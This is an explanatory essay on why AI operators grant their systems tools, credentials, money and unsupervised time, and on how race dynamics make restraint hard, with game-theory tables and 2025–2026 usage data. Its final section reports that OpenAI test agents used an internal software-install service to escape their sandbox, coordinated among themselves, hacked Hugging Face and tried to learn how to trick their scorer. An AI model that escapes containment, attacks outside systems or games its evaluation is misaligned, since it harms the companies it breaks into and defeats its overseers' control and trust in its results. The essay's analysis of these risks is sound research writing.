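# Why AI operators grant their systems power, and why competition makes restraint hard

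## The argument in two steps, and the ideas it needs

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do only as much as people let it. A model that answers questions in a chat window needs very little access, but one that runs a company's purchasing needs passwords, a budget and permission to spend it without asking first. A system's operator is the person or organisation that controls it and decides what it may do. A developer is an organisation that trains AI models, and it is also an operator when it uses its own models.

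Writers on AI risk have argued for decades that operators will keep granting their systems more of these means, even when they see a danger in it. One reason is that a system with more means is more useful. The other is competition, because a developer who holds back may fall behind a less careful rival. If the argument is right, people cannot count on keeping a powerful AI system confined, or on responsible companies making AI safe by each independently choosing to be careful.

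Most of this argument was already in place by 1993, when Vinge wrote in *Technological Singularity* that advances in automation bring such a large competitive advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge also doubted that rules could make a superhuman machine safe, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able, and human competition would then favour the more dangerous version. By 2009, when Shulman wrote *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, several authors had called for regulation to slow the field down, and others had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expressed the worry as a mathematical model, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) restated it for companies in economic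 terms.

At the end of 2026 the main frontier labs, meaning the developers of the most capable AI models, are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Observers disagree about their order. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. He gave them level model scores, yearly revenue of $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, and values of more than a trillion dollars each. Eight days later Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, named Anthropic and Google as the two leaders and put OpenAI in a "down-round trap", where a company can raise new money only at a lower valuation. Meta also builds large models, as do Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma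 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that they were closing the gap by the summer of 2026.

### The premises

The first step of the argument concerns any operator, with or without rivals:

1. An AI system serves its operator better when it has more access, more resources and more freedom to act.
2. So the operator has a reason to grant them, for as long as the expected gain exceeds the operator's own expected loss from accidents.

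The second step concerns developers in competition:

3. Being ahead brings a prize, such as revenue, influence or strategic advantage.
4. Restraint costs a developer usefulness, money or time, so a developer who restrains itself loses ground to one who does not.
5. The danger comes from whichever powerful systems exist, and not only from one's own.
6. So caution by one developer may change who leads without making anyone safer.

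Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, gives a reason to believe premise 1. Suppose an operator asks an advice-only AI system for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources at hand. The AI system is itself one of those resources, and probably an unusually good one, so the best plan will tend to use it as an agent, a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, gives a commercial reason. Firms automate what they can because it cuts costs and often improves the work, and automating the running of a firm means giving the software whatever agency the job requires.

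None of this depends on having rivals. A developer with a permanent monopoly would still have a purchasing system that works better with a budget than without one, but it would have no reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues expect a company that is certain of being first to keep spending on safety to the extent that customers, courts and regulators make it worthwhile. The company's own exposure to accidents also restrains it. Sotala mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 through a software glitch, and suggests that such risks may restrain large established companies, while start-ups see the same technology as a chance to overtake them.

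The second step can also hold where the first does not apply. Two companies might race to release a system that only answers questions, and each might skip a month of testing to release sooner, even though neither has given its system access to any accounts.

The two pressures need different remedies. A merger of all the developers, or a treaty among them, would remove the pressure to hurry, but every operator would still have the same reason to grant access. A technique that made systems equally useful with less access would remove that reason and leave the pressure to hurry. In practice the two pressures act together. In Sotala's example, a firm whose competitors let AI systems run the business has to do the same or lose customers, and then has a further reason to make its own systems more autonomous than theirs.

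### Limiting a system, delaying a release, slowing research

"Restraint" in premise 4 covers several different acts, and treating them as one causes a lot of confusion. Askell and colleagues mention all of them among the costs of responsible development.

A developer can limit what a system may do. For example, it can cap the speed of self-driving cars or require an AI agent to get human approval before spending money. Such limits make the system somewhat less useful, but the developer can continue its research at full speed.

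It can also delay a release. In April 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic had disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. An unreleased model brings in no revenue from outside customers, who may go elsewhere. The developer can still use it internally, so delay protects more against misuse by outsiders than against a system that its own developer cannot control.

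Or it can slow research, by training fewer or smaller models or abandoning a project. OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 after its agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. This kind of restraint gives up capability itself, so premise 4 applies most strongly to it. Advocates of "pacing" want a deliberate slowdown, short of a complete halt, that lets safety work keep up with capabilities.

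Public debate often fails to distinguish vetting AI models from pacing their development. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood of August 2026 to a motor race under a yellow flag, and cited as signs of that mood both a White House plan to vet the most capable models before wide release and the idea of pacing. Vetting applies to releases, so a developer could submit every model for inspection and still train the next one as fast as its computers allowed.

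These boundaries are not strict. Sales pay for computing power, so a long delay eventually slows research. Limits on internal use can slow it too. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and a developer that relies on its own agents this much cannot tightly restrict them without slowing work on their successors.

### Why two careful developers might both race

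Premise 6 is about parties whose best choice depends on what somebody else does, which is the subject of game theory. It also relies on the economic idea of an externality, a harm or benefit that an action brings to people other than those who decide on it or pay for it. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake part. A failure would have endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers, and a company has too little incentive to prevent harm to outsiders unless law or reputation makes it bear the consequences. When a developer speeds up and raises the risk of catastrophe, the added risk to others is a hazard externality.

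Two equally able developers, A and B, each choose either to restrain themselves or to race for a prize worth 10 points (all numbers here are invented). If both make the same choice, each expects half the prize. If only one races, the racer gets all of it. Each developer that races also creates danger, which lowers A's and B's expected results by 2 points each. Each cell lists A's result first.

| | B restrains | B races |
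|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | −2, 8 |
| A races | 8, −2 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 points by racing and 5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and −2 by holding back. Racing is better by 3 points in both cases, because it adds 5 points to A's prize and only 2 points of danger. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 5 each by holding back.

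That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. It is stable but bad for both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S. Here T is the payoff from racing alone, R from joint restraint, P from joint racing and S from restraint alone, and the values in the table are 8 > 5 > 1 > −2. The table leaves out the largest externality, the harm to everyone other than A and B.

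The table also shows a gap between premises 4 and 6. If B races and A holds back, the danger to each is 2 points, rather than the 4 it would be if both raced. A's caution leaves A worse off, but it is not futile. People who say that slowing down alone would achieve nothing are also assuming either that a second racer adds no danger, because one is already enough for disaster, or that the rival would respond by taking greater risks.

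### When each would hold back if the other did

The next case changes one number. The first developer to race now creates a danger that lowers each side's score by 6 points instead of 2, while a second racer still lowers it by only 2 more.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | −6, 4 |
| A races | 4, −6 | −3, −3 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, scoring 5 instead of 4. If B races, A still does better by racing, scoring −3 instead of −6. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and both developers prefer the first. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Neither developer gains by racing against a rival that holds back, so each races only if it fears the other will.

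According to Askell and colleagues, restraint is rational when it has a higher expected value than racing, given the probability that the other side cooperates. With the numbers above, A must be more than 75% sure that B will hold back for restraint to be rational, so at even odds A should race.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma, or assurance game, because it could end in war or in even the winner losing control of its AI. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (the printed table matches their text only if the column player's result comes first). With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a side that is just over 11% confident its rival will do the same. With other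 payoffs, the game can still be an assurance game, yet a developer that is, say, half sure its rival will hold back can do better by racing, so the label alone doesn't settle which choice is better.

The two games differ most clearly when A visibly holds back before B has decided. In the assurance game, B gets 5 for holding back too and 4 for racing, so it holds back, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma racing would get it 8 instead of 5, so it races. Unilateral restraint, which means holding back without any assurance that rivals will do the same, can therefore be a sensible first move in the assurance game but give the rival an advantage in the prisoner's dilemma. Such restraint also has to be visible to work, and outsiders can see a missing product more easily than a slower research programme.

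Which game the developers are playing depends on what each would do once it was confident that its rivals had stopped. Axios called the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement in favour of an international framework for slowing development, and cited competitive pressure as the reason no lab could slow down alone. Neither settles the question. In both tables each side prefers joint restraint to joint racing, so a developer would have reason to support a limit on everyone in either game.

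*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states. The outcome depends on how much harm an uncontrolled system would do, how much the winner gains, how far apart the rivals are and how uncertain the technology is. Racing is the only stable outcome when the feared harm is small compared with the fear of the rival's lead, especially when the rivals are nearly level. If the feared harm is greater, the game can become an assurance game, and if it is greater still, both sides pause. In a lopsided case, which the tables above exclude by making A and B equal, the leader pauses because it fears disaster, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the harm they perceive, whatever the real harm would be. Two optimistic rivals could therefore be forced to race to build a technology that two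 frightened rivals would hold off building if they had reason to trust each other.

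## Why people who control an AI system give it more power to act

Premises 1 and 2 concern the reasons an operator has, with or without rivals, to give an AI system more power to act. Much of the early writing on these reasons responded to a safety proposal to build powerful AI but let it only give advice.

Most of the means are ordinary, the sort of thing a company gives a new employee:

| What the operator grants | What the operator gets for it |
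|---|---|
| Tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code | The system does the job instead of describing how to do it |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | It works directly in the operator's accounts and files, and nobody has to copy data back and forth |
| Money | It buys what a task needs, such as computing time, at the moment it needs it |
| Memory that lasts between sessions | Nobody has to explain the job again, and it can build on last week's work |
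| Time without supervision | It works through the night, at its own speed |
| Authority over other agents | It splits a large job into parts and runs them at once |

Each power an operator grants an AI system also increases the damage a mistake can do. Granting one power makes granting the next more attractive because, for example, a budget is of little use to a system that has no tool for spending it.

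Omohundro (2008) and Shulman (2010) mainly discuss why an AI system might take power or resources without permission, rather than why an operator might grant them. Omohundro argued that self-improving AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman answered that a system with only a plausible chance of defeating humanity would have less reason to fight, and more reason to cooperate, than a very powerful one. Shulman also suggested that people might lower the danger by building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. An operator who followed that advice would give the system resources as a precaution.

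### The price of asking first

The benefit of letting an AI system work unsupervised is easier to calculate than the benefit of giving it any other power. A hypothetical agent that needs 200 actions of 3 seconds each to do a job would finish in 10 minutes if left alone. If a person spent 30 seconds approving each action, the job would take 110 minutes.

If a job takes 110 minutes and 100 of those are spent waiting for approvals, a faster model hardly helps. A model that acts twice as fast cuts the total to 105 minutes, and even an infinitely fast one would need 100. Removing the approvals cuts the total to 10 minutes, making the job 11 times faster.

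This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step used to take. The independent writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, applies it to high-frequency trading, where software buys and sells within fractions of a second. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the software can make the whole process more than twice as fast. As AI gets faster, supervision therefore takes up a larger share of the total time. A 30-second check adds 10% to an action that takes the system five minutes, but makes a 3-second action take 11 times as long.

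Whether the checks are worth the money depends on the harm they prevent. Suppose the reviewer's 100 minutes cost the operator $100, and the checks remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that would cost the operator $50,000. The checks save the operator $50 on average, which is less than they cost, so an operator that cares only about its own accounts drops them. If the same mistake would also cause $200,000 of harm to customers and strangers, the checks prevent $250 of expected harm for $100, but the operator still gains by dropping them unless somebody makes it pay for the harm to others.

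An operator can also require approval only for risky actions, such as payments or deletions. If 10 of the 200 actions are risky and a person approves only those, the job takes 15 minutes. This keeps most of the speed and perhaps most of the protection, provided that somebody can tell in advance which actions are risky.

Human checks may also get worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 the human partners' mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. A reviewer who no longer understands what is going on adds delay and some errors. But chess is a favourable case for this argument, because everyone can see that the program plays better and a mistake can only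 lose a game. With an AI purchasing agent, the operator may not learn for months whether the reviewer was catching any mistakes.

### From advice to action

Holden Karnofsky, whose proposal Gwern quotes at length, argued in the early 2010s for keeping AI as a "tool". In his description, software first calculates which action would score best. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool shows it to a person, who decides. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores several routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky thought that a very general AI system built like this could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

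His proposal depends on calculating and executing being separate steps. But if they are separate, an operator who has such a tool only needs to add the execution step to have an agent.

Armstrong argues that the best plan for a goal will tend to use the AI system itself as an agent, which is meant to show why the operator would want to give the system power to act. In *Tools want to become agents*, he adds that the plan need not be explicit about this. It might involve copying the software into another design that acts, or turn the tool into an agent as a side effect of something complicated. It might also have people consult the system often and always do what it recommends, which is nearly the same as making it an agent.

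A commenter objected that a tool does nothing by default, so a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop has no reason to create an agent that keeps making them. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, but the plan may still turn it into an agent. He also acknowledged that his example was a toy one and that the main question was how far it applies to real systems.

The argument probably carries over only in part, because it concerns the best plan among all possible plans when nothing in the request counts against handing over control. An operator who asks for the best plan that leaves payments to the finance department will get a different plan, probably a slower one. Another commenter suggested that people may give a tool one small power after another because each addition looks sensible at the time, which doesn't require a superintelligent planner. The 110-minute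 job shows how that could happen. Without deciding to trust the system in general, an operator could stop requiring approval for one kind of action that has never gone wrong.

Gwern makes a stronger claim, that the best agent will always do at least as well as the best tool. An agent can act as a tool by choosing not to act. If it has enough data to learn when acting helps, it can match the tool where acting doesn't help and beat it where acting does. But this argument compares only ability. Operators also have to pay for the system and live with its mistakes, so they can be better off with a less able tool.

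### Whether acting also makes a system smarter

The second half of Gwern's case is that an AI system can learn more when it chooses its own data or actions. A program learning to recognise animals from 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would learn little from another dog. If it can ask for cats, it learns more from the same number of pictures. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains very little information about gripping. An arm that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again can improve. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and finding positions that the records did not contain.

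If this is right, a system that can only give advice will give worse advice than one that can also act, because it has had fewer chances to learn by doing.

But learning of this kind mostly requires no power over anything outside the computer. Choosing the next photograph requires no password, and AlphaGo's moves in self-play changed only a simulated board. The "actions" Gwern describes even include a network's choices about which part of an image to spend computation on. Developers therefore have a good reason to train AI systems by letting them act, but operators have a much weaker reason to give those systems access to things like their bank details. Operators have a stronger reason when a system can learn something only from the world. For example, a system can find out how customers respond to a new price only if somebody changes the price, and it finds out faster if it can change the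 price itself.

### Three reasons to build agents at all

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that AI could permanently disempower humanity. One premise is that people have an incentive to build systems that are very capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Before giving reasons to build such systems, he lists reasons people might not. Many tasks, such as translation or classifying proteins, seem to need no planning. Specialised systems are often better at a narrow job, and the danger of systems that plan is a reason to prefer other kinds.

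He sets three considerations against these: usefulness, the available techniques, and by-products. Usefulness matters because running an experiment or selling a product means choosing actions by their likely results in situations nobody has met before.

Developers may build agents even for jobs that don't require them, because the cheapest way to automate many jobs at once may be to train one general system with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to each job. Carlsmith compares this to making tables. If flammable wood is the only affordable material, manufacturers have an incentive to use it, even though no customer wants a table to burn.

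Training can give a system abilities that nobody intended, as by-products. For example, a system trained only to predict text might learn to plan internally, because planning helps with prediction, and its designers might not notice.

He puts the most weight on usefulness, and writes that it would be a substantial comfort if agents turned out to have no special advantage at the tasks people want done. He is wary of his own reasoning, because people have often predicted that AI would need some human ability to do a task since humans use that ability, and he thinks those predictions have a poor record.

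Four years later, developers were selling agents as their main product. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, collects their statements from 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft built its developer conference around the "age of AI agents", and Google announced agents that learn a task after one demonstration by a user. According to the page, developers are selling agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. These announcements are evidence of what companies expected to sell, but usage data are a better test of how much power customers give agents.

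### What an economy of tools would give up

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, tries to estimate the whole difference by comparing two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045.

In Tool World, AI helps human researchers have ideas but never replaces a worker. One researcher with AI is worth between 1.1 and 1.9 researchers without it. In Agent World, AI systems also do research on their own and join the workforce. Labour is L in Tool World and L + ωN in Agent World, where L is the number of human workers, N is the number of agents, and ω is the number of average workers one agent is worth. Sytsma lets ω range from 1 to 10. N grows with spending on computing hardware, and from some year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware can make N grow faster still as agents begin to replicate themselves.

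Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so he ran the model 1,000 times with different ones.

| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean size of economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World ends up 3.55 times as large as Tool World, but a few runaway results raise that average considerably. After 20 years, an economy growing at the median rate of 4.6% would be only about 1.7 times as large as one growing at 2%. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power. Agents added little where they made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, and growth was extremely fast only where they made up 90% or more.

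Much of the result follows from the model's assumptions, as Sytsma acknowledges. The human population limits growth in Tool World by definition, but not in Agent World. The model also assumes that agents are safe, that they can perfectly replace human workers, and that the economy adjusts without unemployment or unrest. Studies of existing AI suggest that it complements human labour more than it replaces it, which is closer to Tool World. The figures are best read as a generous estimate of what is at stake. A particular company can't use them to determine whether an agent would outperform a tool in, for example, its accounts department.

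The report estimates that, to justify the lost growth, the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output, depending on how strongly one dislikes risk. Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest, given that the dangers of the alternative may include human extinction. If the growth gap lasted beyond 2045, the threshold would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times 2025 output.

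That calculation assumes a planner who receives all the gains and suffers all the harm, but no operator is in that position. A company keeps the money it saves by using agents and pays for only some of the accidents, so every company could prefer agents even where the economy as a whole would do better with tools. Delay is also expensive in the model. If agents become able to replicate a year earlier, the gain is worth about 60% of a year's output in the median run, at a discount rate of 8%.

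### Work that needs no agent

Much office work is repetitive, and a fixed procedure can often handle it more cheaply than an agent. A company that handles 10,000 similar invoices a month can write the steps down once: read the invoice, compare it with the order, and pass any mismatch to a person. It needs an AI model only for the reading. The company doesn't pay for the computation an agent would use to decide what to do next, and it can test every path through the procedure before using it. Even Gwern concedes that more flexible systems are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train.

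This objection seems correct, and it narrows premise 1. Operators have a reason to grant the means that help with a particular job, and many jobs need few. But the objection is only partly reassuring. A fixed procedure works only where somebody has foreseen the cases, which rules out much of the best-paid work, such as finding an unknown fault in a large program. A bounded system can also have a lot of power. If the invoice procedure pays every matching bill without human approval, it has credentials, money and no supervisor, even though it does no planning.

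Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, took the idea much further. In his model of AI services, people get the benefits of very advanced AI from many narrow systems, each doing its own task, with no single agent in charge. In Gwern's one-line summary, Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agency.

Carlsmith accepts that the individual systems might be narrow, but considers what they do together. For example, a chief executive's job could be automated using several systems. One predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the first will rate highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. Together they run the company, as they were designed to, even though none of the four is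 trying to do so on its own.

The modular version has an advantage, because a person can take over one of its parts, such as judging the ethics in place of the third system. But the company can then move only as fast as that person, and the arithmetic of the 110-minute job applies again. Carlsmith therefore expects pressure towards fuller automation, though Drexler disputes how strong that pressure would be. Drexler also does not claim that services would make agents harmless. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

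### Systems that only answer questions

A stricter safeguard is an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions, which Nick Bostrom discussed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Gwern summarises him, an oracle would be fairly easy to isolate, and for some problems people could check its answers with little effort. It might still give answers that steer its users towards easier questions. Even an oracle that worked perfectly would give immense power to its owner.

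Restricting an AI system to advice does not restrict its effects if people follow the advice. Google Maps controls no cars, but so many drivers follow its directions that it changes the traffic it predicts. Users check a system less carefully the more often it is right, and a user who carries out every recommendation without reading it only adds delay. A user who reads the recommendations can refuse one, which is a real protection, but whether an operator will accept the delay depends a good deal on the job. In drug development, an AI system might pick out promising chemicals for doctors to test in trials. The trials take years, so letting the system order them without asking anybody would save almost no time. In high-frequency trading, waiting for a person to approve each trade would destroy the business. Systems that only give advice, called oracles, should therefore last longest in work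 where something other than the human decision causes most of the delay.

### Operators who pay for their own mistakes

The risk of losing a lot of money ought to make operators careful about granting an AI system too much power. Carlsmith expects that developers who could not stop their cleaning robots from killing cats would have trouble selling the robots, so the harm would not become widespread. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith therefore does not expect anybody to knowingly deploy systems that already misbehave in obvious ways.

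Carlsmith worries about a system that does well in every test and is clearly useful, but would seek power in some situation the tests did not include. Its operator may sincerely think it safe. An operator with doubts still has a profit motive, and perhaps the prospect of gaining prestige or curing a disease, and the system may earn money for years before anything goes wrong. The operator may also expect to contain any failure. Carlsmith notes that deployment is sometimes a series of small decisions, each giving the system a little more influence.

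Carlsmith illustrates the temptation with chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than people. They live in a laboratory and solve problems in return for food and entertainment, and they would seize power if that got them more of either. They can also design vaccines and win elections for whoever consults them. Carlsmith thinks somebody would use them in a bad pandemic. The example makes the temptation easy to understand, but Carlsmith assumes that the chimpanzees would take over given the chance, and whether AI systems would do so is a separate question.

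An operator is also restrained only by its own losses. Each deployment may add very little to the chance of a catastrophe, so a sensible operator can ignore its share, even though the risk from thousands of deployments adds up. The more operators there are, the more likely it is that one is overconfident or doesn't care. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that some operators might free an AI system for criminal or terrorist purposes, or on ethical grounds, and a threat to profits would not deter them.

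None of this makes recklessness inevitable. Carlsmith observes that pharmaceutical companies gain a great deal from being first but have not raced each other to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and the market hold them back. Liability would also change how much AI operators gain from dropping safety checks. In the example of the reviewer who costs $100, the operator gained $50 on average by dropping the checks. If a court would also make it pay for the strangers' $200,000 loss, it would instead lose $150 on average. Liability is a weaker deterrent for the largest accidents, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

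## How much access and autonomy operators grant today

If access makes an AI system more useful, we would expect operators to grant more of it as they learn what the system can do, and to take some back when it causes them serious harm. We can roughly test the first prediction with data on how people use AI agents, and the second with an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

### What users let a coding agent do

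The most detailed data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which studied millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some took place in Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. The rest came from products that customers built on its models, where Anthropic could see only individual tool calls, such as running a program or sending a message. It sampled 998,481 of these calls and had Claude estimate the risk, autonomy and human involvement in each.

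Anthropic measured Claude Code's autonomy by the length of a turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. This is a rough proxy, because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn even if the user gives it as much freedom. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest one in a thousand turns got longer.

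| | Earlier, or newer users | Later, or experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Length that one turn in a thousand exceeds | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

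The approval figures are the most direct test of the incentive. Claude Code asks permission for each action unless the user sets it to run without asking, and experienced users do this about twice as often as new ones. But the experienced and new users are partly different people. The study covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

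Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often. Anthropic attributes this to users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. This is plausible, and it would mean users can drop approvals without giving up control. But the reasons for interrupting are mostly mundane. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing a dangerous action is not among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented one.

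People supervise agents less closely on more complex tasks. In customers' own products, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is the problem with the 200-action job described earlier. Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it.

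Approvals may not have offered much protection anyway. Anthropic reported in a separate engineering article that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. At that rate, a person checking all 200 actions would refuse 14. The figure doesn't show whether people read the requests they accepted or clicked without looking, but Anthropic thought fatigue was enough of a problem to build an "auto mode" that needs fewer approvals. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make an agent safe, but noted that auto mode would have failed to prevent the unwanted action in 11% of cases. He worries most about prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

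Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it concluded from its study that regulators should not require human approval of every action, which is a reason to read its interpretation with some care. Other research supports the basic pattern, however. Sarkar (2025), whom Anthropic cites, found that experienced developers are more likely to accept agent-written code.

### AI developers as their own customers

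Frontier labs mostly describe their own use of AI by the share of their code it writes. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code, and the quarterly output of the company's engineers had risen eightfold by May 2026, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*, an automated news summary. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% a year later and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

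These numbers are a poor measure of autonomy, because an engineer who specifies every function in detail and checks every line can still have an AI system write all the code. At Google, human developers review what the AI writes.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). A person may also have reviewed some of the other 12% or so. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that parts of AI research were becoming automated, but that humans remained involved and the work as a whole had not sped up significantly.

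A month later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true if AI speeds up many steps while a slower one, such as a human decision or a wait for computing power, sets the overall pace. The October finding is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI has brought faster releases. The settings also differed, since rapid self-improvement counts as a danger in a safety report but as an achievement in an interview about recent progress.

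Anthropic's data on its own staff come closer to measuring autonomy. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times staff intervened per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We would expect this pattern if operators loosen control because a system has become more reliable. The data don't establish that greater autonomy raised the success rate, since Anthropic was also improving the models and the product.

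### Operators who hold back

Many people rarely or never use AI at work, let alone as an agent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. Low use is weak evidence of caution, because some workers, such as bricklayers, may have little need for AI.

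Companies that use agents usually keep some limits on them. In Anthropic's sample of customers' tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be involved in 73%, though that figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample. Pan and colleagues (2025), in a survey that Anthropic cites, found that agents in commercial use tend to be simple and supervised by humans.

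Anthropic calls the difference between what models can handle and what users let them do a "deployment overhang". It cites the steady growth of the longest turns, with no jump when a new model came out, which suggests that users were slowly catching up with abilities the models already had. It also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing that figure directly with the length of a turn, because METR measured how long a human would need. The estimate is also for tasks the model completes successfully half the time. An operator who needs the job done correctly 99 times in 100 has good reason to hand over much shorter tasks, so some of the overhang may be sensible caution.

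Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model would have to fail a task rather than work around a restriction, which would make it less useful whenever a restriction blocked the task. When the article appeared, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

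### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

Two months before Microsoft's draft appeared, agents at OpenAI did what the draft forbids. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had denied the agents internet access but let them use an internal service for installing software. The agents used that service as a message board and a route to the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into an application that another company's customer was running on a cloud platform.

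OpenAI had asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. The groups identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of those agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents could already produce the answers to their test without solving the problems properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

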